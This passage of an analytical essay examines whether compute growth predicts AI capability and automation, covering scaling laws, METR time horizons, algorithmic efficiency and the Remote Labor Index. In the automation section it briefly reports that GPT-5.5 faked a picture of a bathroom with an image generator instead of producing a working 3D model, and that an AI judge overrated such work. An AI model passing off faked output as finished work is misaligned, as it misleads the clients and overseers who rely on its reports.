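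Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic. Five years after his date, the RTX 5090's 32-bit speed was about 1/200 of his first estimate of the brain's speed and 1/100 of his second. Even its advertised speed for 4-bit numbers, about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, was below both.

### The AI that arrived

A home computer with this card can run a freely available model that holds a fluent conversation and writes working code, but the computer does not have a humanlike mind. The most capable systems run in data centres. Moravec dismissed that approach in 1998, asking why anyone would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person when millions of real people were available. But one trained model can serve millions of users, so companies now spend far more than $20 million on a single training run. Moravec knew that developers could copy a trained program, but he still based his predicted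 date on the $1,000 machine.

Moravec's landscape, which ranks human skills by how hard they are to automate, has held up in part. Computers can now do what he placed in the foothills. One beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AI systems now prove new theorems. He placed conversation and hand-eye coordination at a similar height among the peaks, but AI has mastered conversation well before hand-eye coordination. Progress has been similarly uneven on Cotra's 2020 list of work that short-horizon systems could take over. AI has gone much further in programming and research assistance than in the tying, folding and gluing that people do in factories.

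If human-level AI arrives by 2030, Moravec and Kurzweil will both have been right about the decade. Moravec's success with hardware is good evidence that a long extrapolation of computing power can work, but not that 10¹⁴ instructions per second are enough for a mind, because a card that fast exists and no desktop computer yet has a human-level mind. A correct date would support Kurzweil even less, because his hardware forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 100. An AI that passed his test in 2029 would have done so without the cheap computer that was supposed to make it possible.

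The pattern is reversed with Cotra, who came close on physical compute but seems to have set her date for AI too late. For all three, growth in hardware was easier to predict than how much computing power a machine would need. A match between a predicted date and events is also less impressive when there were so many dates to choose from. Moravec alone had pointed to the mid-1980s, the late 1990s and the 2020s.

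## Does more compute bring more capability?

The simplest evidence that compute makes AI more capable is that the two have grown together for decades. Unfortunately, any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear to be closely related. Suppose some measure of capability, *Y*, grows at rate *a* and compute, *C*, grows at rate *b*, for unrelated reasons. The logarithm of each rises in a straight line over time, and eliminating time from the two equations gives

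$$\log Y = \text{constant} + \frac{a}{b}\,\log C$$

A statistical regression would then attribute 100% of the growth in capability to compute. It would do the same for anything else that had grown steadily, such as the number of AI papers published each year. To measure the effect of compute, researchers have to vary it while holding the method fixed, for example by training the same model design at several sizes.

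### Chess, weather and oil

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with performance in five fields, mostly over several decades.

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 more rating points | 88% |
| Go programs since 1990 | 246 more rating points | 49% |
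| US temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Prediction of protein structures | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

In every field studied, multiplying computing power by a given factor adds a roughly constant amount to performance. The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the computing power used grew by about half every year. The protein result rests on only five data points. The BP figures exclude a time trend, because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

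The reason is easiest to see in chess. A program that considers ten possible moves at each turn has to examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six ahead. Similarly, doubling the resolution of a weather model in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

On the Elo scale, which chess and Go use, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of ten to one, so an extra 242 points multiplies the odds by about four. The linear improvement in chess programs' ratings is therefore an exponential improvement in their odds.

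Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that data over time can't normally establish causation, so they rely on experiments within each field. US government forecasters, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to test whether a faster computer would help. The engineers who built Deep Blue expected about 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in its speed, close to the 242 in the table. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, presumably because the extra computing power helps.

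This is good evidence that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of the progress in chess. Programs improved over the same years as hardware, so a regression on computing power alone attributes the gains from both to hardware. One experiment that Thompson and colleagues cite found that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. Better programs must have contributed a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with only 12% of the progress coming from everything except computing power.

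*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes an earlier review in which Grace tried to separate the effects of better hardware and better algorithms in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the combined gains. Grace thought her figures probably overstated typical algorithmic progress, because people tend to study problems on which progress is fast.

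### Scaling laws

Language models allow a cleaner test. Developers can train the same design at many sizes and measure its *loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text it has not seen before. As compute increases, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + k\,C^{-a}$$

Here *L*∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows.

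In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. At that rate, ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), using different data, found an exponent of 0.154. At that rate, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes 90 times the compute.

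Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text), so developers can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into the model. Hoffmann's team found that the model and the data should grow equally fast, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large. This is known as Chinchilla scaling, after a model the team trained. Later researchers traced the earlier recommendation to flaws in how Kaplan's team ran and analysed its experiments, including the small size of its models.

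Because the experimenters change only the scale, these curves show that more compute lowers loss, at least over the range that developers have tested, and not just that the two are correlated.

### From prediction error to finished tasks

A lower loss is useful only if it lets the model do something. Loss is an average over all the text, and much of that text is easy to predict, so a model can learn a valuable skill while the average hardly changes.

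A small drop in a model's error rate can also greatly improve its performance on tasks with many steps. Suppose a model makes independent mistakes and can't recover from any of them. If it gets 2% of steps wrong, it completes 36% of 50-step tasks and 2% of 200-step tasks. If it gets 1% wrong, it completes 61% and 13%, and the longest task it can finish at least half the time roughly doubles, from 34 steps to about 69. Real systems sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the same drop in error rate can matter much more for some tasks than for others.

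Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems for AI, add a further distortion. A benchmark that is far too hard for two models gives both a score of zero, and one that is far too easy gives both full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, *C*ₘ, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

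$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C_m - D)\big)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and *α* sets its steepness. Fitting the function to 179 models and 38 benchmarks puts all the models on a single scale, which Epoch AI rescales for its Capabilities Index. The capability of leading models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year.

The same models' time horizons grew exponentially, because each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. A rise of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear or exponential growth in capability, and the answer depends largely on the choice of scale. An employer's direct concern is whether the system can do a particular job.

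In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression accounts for each model's developer and approximate release date, so it comes closer to holding the method fixed than a simple time trend does. Ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of success on MMLU-Pro, a typical benchmark of broad knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, or 90% to 95%.

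Compute is a poor guide to how well an individual model performs. It explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all models, and 45% among those from major developers. Some developers got the same performance with as little as one sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed. Even within a company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

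Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. But the last frontier model in their data is GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 and that used compute inefficiently by OpenAI's own standards. Ending there makes compute look more important than it would if the data ran a few months longer, to GPT-5.

### A model of time horizons

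A time horizon suits the automation index better than a test score does, because it is measured in working time. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows or estimates how long a skilled person takes. It then fits a curve relating a system's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

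Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how time horizons depend on compute. They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, *AC*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If *g* stands for the growth rate of each quantity, then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where *ε* is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute.

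Whitfill and colleagues also assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

A larger *β* means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and a larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that its growth rate is proportional to *E*^λ divided by *A*^β. For that rate to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, so

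$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, *g*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which in this model implies that *ε* was constant too. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

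Both quantities could grow steadily even if they were unrelated, so their growth can't confirm the model. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested part of it using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, families of language models that use nearly the same algorithms at different sizes. If *ε* is constant, plotting the time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope. They inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores for most of the 30 data points, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does.

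A single slope fitted well, with training compute explaining 90.6% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. But the lines flattened at the top, so the largest models gained less than expected. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models got larger. Developers probably kept that ratio closer to constant in the models METR has tested. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the falling ratio by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under Chinchilla scaling. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9% but left some flattening, and they don't regard the test as decisive.

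The fitted slope, *ε*, is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons kept pace with compute in the historical data only because algorithms were also improving.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on what drives algorithmic progress, which the test can't show because it holds algorithms fixed. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate, so with *ε* at 0.45, algorithmic efficiency grew slightly faster than compute. If algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. If algorithms would improve just as fast with slower compute growth, halving it reduces the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter.

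In a version of their model that also includes researchers' labour, Whitfill and colleagues found that halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%. All their versions leave out the possibility that AI systems do so much of the research that progress accelerates without more compute.

They then applied the main version to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In this projection, OpenAI's systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halved in 2028, for example, a milestone due in 2029 on the old trend would arrive in 2030, and one due in 2033 would arrive in 2038.

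If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. A one-week time horizon at 50% reliability arrives two years late in the main version and seven years late in a version that allows for diminishing returns.

### Faster progress since 2024

Time horizons have recently grown much faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Time horizons become 3.6 times as long each year at the rate since 2019, and about 17 times as long at the rate since 2024.

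If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, growth in compute should have sped up too. Doubling every 89 days is 2.2 times as fast as doubling every 196 days, so compute that had been growing fourfold a year would have had to start growing about twentyfold a year.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, according to rough estimates in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Even if each dollar bought nearly twice as much computing in 2025, OpenAI's research compute would have grown only about 3.4-fold. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but the largest models weren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

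*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the faster progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning had used very little compute, so developers could increase that amount enormously without adding much to the total. The post forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a substantial part of the compute budget. By its calculation, two years of faster growth would still have left time horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend.

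On this account, capability doesn't grow in proportion to compute over a couple of years, but it could over a decade, as sudden gains from new methods average out. Whitfill and colleagues' equation describes a long-run growth rate. But a forecaster who used it in early 2024 would have badly underestimated progress over the following two years, and nobody knows when another new method will bring a sudden gain.

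Other benchmarks also suggest that progress sped up. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated data sets that contained none, so their finding is useful mainly as support for METR's result. The apparent change came several months before the first models that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain it.

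METR's longest measurements are its least certain. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 3 hours to more than 12. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the others. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The figure of 16 hours or more that METR reported in May 2026 is therefore in a range where it has little evidence of how long tasks take people.

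The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's previous tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 89 days for the new ones. When METR switched to the new tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new tasks may be better, but they measure a slightly different quantity. Because they mostly involve software, they can't show that AI has improved as fast at other kinds of work.

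### How quickly algorithms improve

If growth in compute didn't speed up in 2024, some other cause of progress must have. Researchers usually group the other causes under algorithmic efficiency, which they measure by the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A threefold improvement in a year means a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. The measure often includes the effects of better data as well as better algorithms.

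| Source | Period | Improvement per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Matching one image-recognition program |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | Published results of past language models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Experiments on small models, extrapolated |
| Mertens and colleagues | early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5-fold | Scores on MMLU-Pro |
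| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) | METR's time horizons |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Combined benchmarks |

The estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) amounts to a 22,000-fold improvement over the whole period. The more recent estimates are highly uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from almost no algorithmic improvement to a contribution far larger than that of hardware and spending combined.

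The reason for this wide range lies in the method. Ho and colleagues first use families of Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability when the method is fixed. They then subtract the effect of compute from the progress of leading models and attribute the remainder, about 0.3 units of capability a year, to better algorithms. To express the remainder as a saving in compute, they divide it by *k*, the effect of compute on capability, and take an exponential:

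$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

A small error in *k* greatly changes the estimated annual improvement because *k* appears inside an exponential. The original Llama and Llama 2 imply annual improvements of 5-fold and 4-fold, but Llama 3.1 gained less from extra compute and implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less because it is far above earlier estimates and they can't explain why, but they found no good reason to leave it out.

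Even with that caution, algorithms rival compute as a source of progress. The 0.3 units a year that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms is slightly more than half of the 0.55 units by which leading models improved. Genewein and colleagues combine threefold algorithmic improvement with their figures for hardware and investment:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. At the unrounded rate, a 1,000-fold increase would take 2.9 years. It would take 2.2 years if algorithms improved sixfold a year, and 5.2 years if they stopped improving.

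### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the changes to transformers since 2017 gave small savings that did not depend on scale. Together with the switch to transformers, these changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in the smallest experiments. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so innovations overlap, and this method exaggerates progress.

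The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced, grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77-fold for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. The move to Chinchilla scaling also helped large models more than small ones. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

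That percentage depends on a long extrapolation. The curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the 2023 comparison is at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a million times more. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352-fold figure considerably, and LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them for as long as they have tuned transformers. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits transformers with a much smaller share, about a fifth of the total gains, though it notes that this could be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more compute.

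If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what other researchers call algorithmic progress results from growth in compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. Developers got much larger gains only by training much larger models. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, as Whitfill and colleagues assume for a different reason.

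The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger transformers and adds one improvement that always halves the compute needed. The saving over ordinary transformers stays at twofold every year, so measured progress is zero. Against LSTMs, the saving grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. That growth comes from the increase in compute, so a forecaster who extrapolates the 63% counts the increase twice.

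### GPT-5 and the parts of a compute budget

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each new numbered generation of GPT. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it performed better on many useful tasks.

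Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how OpenAI divided its compute. Developers first *pre-train* a model to predict text and then *post-train* it to be useful, increasingly with reinforcement learning. Until about 2024, pre-training typically used 100 times as much compute as post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reinforcement learning methods, the developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million.

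Developers can't repeat this saving indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of the pre-training budget to all of it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would mean a large increase in total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

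The training figure also leaves out much of the compute used to develop a model such as GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* drew on the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and also found that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. A developer may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and there is no agreed rule for whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

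Models trained with the new methods also use more compute each time someone runs them, because they work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but at a substantially higher cost per answer. Two systems with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on how much reinforcement learning they received and how long they are allowed to run before answering.

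A forecaster predicting what the next model will be able to do needs separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference. A firm that wants an existing capability can look at the price of a given result, which falls with better algorithms as well as cheaper chips. Genewein and colleagues report estimates that this price has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, compared with 1.5-fold for the hardware alone. Part of that fall comes from competition between AI companies, so the price may not keep falling at the same rate.

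## Does more capability bring more automation?

An automation index counts a task as automatable once machines have enough compute for it. But an employer also needs the machine to be able to do the task at all, get it right often enough, and cost less than a person, including the cost of setting it up and checking its work. A single index merges these three thresholds, though a machine can cross one years before the next.

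Suppose a firm tries an AI system first on every job and gives the job to a person whenever the system fails. A person costs *h* per job. Each attempt by the AI costs *a*, checking the result costs *c*, and the firm spreads a set-up cost of *S* over *n* jobs. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, the firm saves money only when

$$p\,h > a + c + \frac{S}{n}$$

For a given system, cheaper compute lowers only *a*, the cost of the AI's attempt. If a lawyer charges $300 for a memo, the AI's attempt costs $2, checking it takes $100 of the lawyer's time and set-up comes to $10 a memo, the AI has to succeed at least 37% of the time to save money. If compute became ten times cheaper, the attempt would cost 20 cents, but the required success rate would still be about 37%.

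The formula assumes that checking catches every mistake. If it doesn't, the firm needs a much more reliable system, especially for work with many steps. The analyst firm Signal65 estimates that a model which completes 98.6% of single jobs finishes about 90% of five-step workflows in IT, its hardest role. With a 1.4% failure rate on single jobs, a firm running 10,000 of them a month would have about 140 failures to find.

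Set-up costs have kept people in work that machines could already do. *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 study by Svanberg and others that Thompson and colleagues cite, estimated what it would cost US firms to build computer vision systems for tasks the technology could handle. At the prices of the time, automation would have been cheaper than workers for tasks that made up only 23% of the wages paid for such work. In the study's example, five bakers earning $48,000 a year each spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save the bakery $14,400 a year, far less than the system would cost. If system costs halved every year, automation would be cheaper for half of the vision tasks by 2026, but still not for all of them in 2042.

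Those estimates are out of date because they assume that each firm adapts a system to its own task. A general-purpose model spreads most of its development cost over millions of users, which makes *S* much smaller. Each firm still has to connect the model to its records and change how people work, and the best models are expensive to run. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a SemiAnalysis article, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) judge that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks. A more capable model can therefore extend the range of tasks AI can do without extending the range it can do cheaply.

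### Trials with professionals

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, ran two randomised trials that relate a model's training compute to the output of the people who use it. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator worked with one of 13 language models or without AI. A task took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with it. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Translators who were slow on an initial test without AI gained more from a tenfold increase (21.1%) than those who were fast (4.9%).

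The second trial produced weaker evidence. In another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with about 6% less time on a task, but if compute had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that large about 31% of the time. The effect of a model's release date was clearer, and each year of progress cut the time by about 8%.

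Merali attributes 56% of that yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms. This split is doubtful because the estimate is imprecise and because the share attributed to compute may include some of the benefit of better algorithms. The trial assigned people to models at random, but newer models generally had more compute, and the models also differed in many other ways.

At face value, these results imply that 1,000 times the training compute would cut the translators' time by about a third and the other professionals' time by about a sixth. Those savings are valuable, but they are very different from machines taking over a task once computing power passes a threshold.

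On tasks of analysis and writing, Merali also graded answers that the models produced alone. These improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had, so they improved the work of the weakest models and made the work of the strongest worse. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, and the best model's answer would usually have earned this bonus unchanged, so many participants presumably couldn't tell how good it was.

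An employer could get the full benefit of those models only by removing the person from the task. Trials of AI assistance may therefore understate how much capable models encourage automation, at least for short written work. They are less informative about work that involves several pieces of software. AI raised earnings on such tasks by only $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 for analysis and writing, but the participants had simple chatbots with little access to tools. AI agents, which can operate software themselves, have since removed much of that limitation.

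Merali uses the second trial to project that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by labour's share of the cost (57%) and a 175% gain in speed. Acemoglu's method, on which the calculation is based, uses the fraction of cost saved instead of the gain in speed. Work done 2.75 times as fast takes 64% less labour, which gives a productivity gain of about 7%. The calculation also holds the share of exposed tasks constant for ten years, though an automation index is supposed to forecast that share.

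### Handing over the whole project

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measure automation more directly. They bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and gave AI agents the original briefs and files. One project asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

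When the Remote Labor Index (RLI) launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on about 38, or 15.8%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 followed at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Scale AI's RLI leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so the current best rate may well be higher.

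Better models account for only part of the increase. The evaluators raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $150 for Fable 5. They also gave the newer agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful, but it has not yet worked out how much the larger budgets contributed.

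Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects, but a client who tried it first on every project would save less than 15.8% of their costs, because they would also pay for the attempts and the checking. This assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The average project cost $632.60, and 15.8% of that is about $100. By the formula above, the client would save money only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than $100 per project, which is below the agent's maximum budget. For a project at the median price of $200, the limit is about $32.

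Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of cost, "autoflation", which is the fall in the total cost of all the projects when a client uses the cheapest successful method for each one. Because it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, it applies only to a client who knows in advance which projects the AI can do. Such a client would save much more than one who has to find out by trying.

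Partial success helps less than a test score suggests, because a manager who receives two thirds of an acceptable report may need longer to repair it than to write a new one. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But when Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

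Even a high automation rate would leave part of the job undone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks to rise as AI becomes more useful in practice. But the tasks come with clear instructions and most of the necessary material, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical labour, work that involves talking to clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge.

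### Three measures that move at different speeds

Two other measures track automation outside test conditions. Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI.

| Measure | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that the best agent completes to a professional standard | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, under eight months later |
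| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Census Bureau survey | US firms that use AI | About 18%, November 2025 | About 22%, July 2026 |

The training compute of leading models usually grows about threefold in eight months. Over a similar period, the automation rate for freelance projects rose sixfold, while the share of firms using AI rose by about a fifth. Anthropic's figure rose more than 26-fold in six months. No single conversion rate from compute to automation could fit all three increases.

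Much of the difference between the Remote Labor Index and the Census figure comes from what they measure. The index measures whether agents can do a job, and they started close to zero, so a few dozen extra successes multiplied their score. The Census figure counts firms that use AI, so it does not change when a company goes from drafting emails with AI to running its whole accounts department with it. It can also rise without any automation, when a firm's staff start using AI as an assistant. Firms that have never used AI need time to choose a product, train people and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model does not remove those delays.

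Anthropic faces almost none of these obstacles. It makes the model and employs experts in using it, and much of its work is programming, which AI does well. But it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, which is a reason for caution. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the humans passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see this, but an AI judge that struggles with 3D software would miss it.

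Anthropic's raters do a different job, so their error could be larger, smaller or in the other direction. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, which suggests that such ratings show a rise more reliably than they show its size.

### Physical work

All of this concerns work on a computer. Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make machines match adults at reasoning and board games than to make them match a small child at seeing and moving about, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is a recent addition that people do slowly and badly. Physical skills feel easy because a large and highly developed part of the brain handles them unconsciously.

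On this account, robots would catch up once compute became cheap enough, so the paradox does not undermine a compute index. Korinek and Suh treat it as support for theirs.

More computing power may not give robots everything they need. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but no comparable record exists of the forces and movements of a mechanic's hands. Robots also need motors, sensors and fingers, whose prices don't follow the price of chips. A robot catching a falling glass can't spend ten minutes computing a better response, as a language model can.

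Remote control can separate these explanations, because a person steering a robot supplies a whole human brain's worth of computation and a lifetime's experience. If the robot still can't do the task, the problem is in its body or in the signals between it and the operator. If it can, the robot needs better control, which more compute or better training data might provide.

Bara considers the extreme case, in which no amount of compute can replace people in some essential physical tasks. In his version of Restrepo's model, labour's share of income settles at a positive constant instead of falling to zero. If physical work has a weight of 0.5 in production, workers keep half of all income however much compute there is. This result depends on how easily plentiful mental work can make up for scarce physical work. If substitution were harder, as in Korinek and Suh's settings, the remaining workers'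 share of income would rise towards 100%, while physical work held back output growth.

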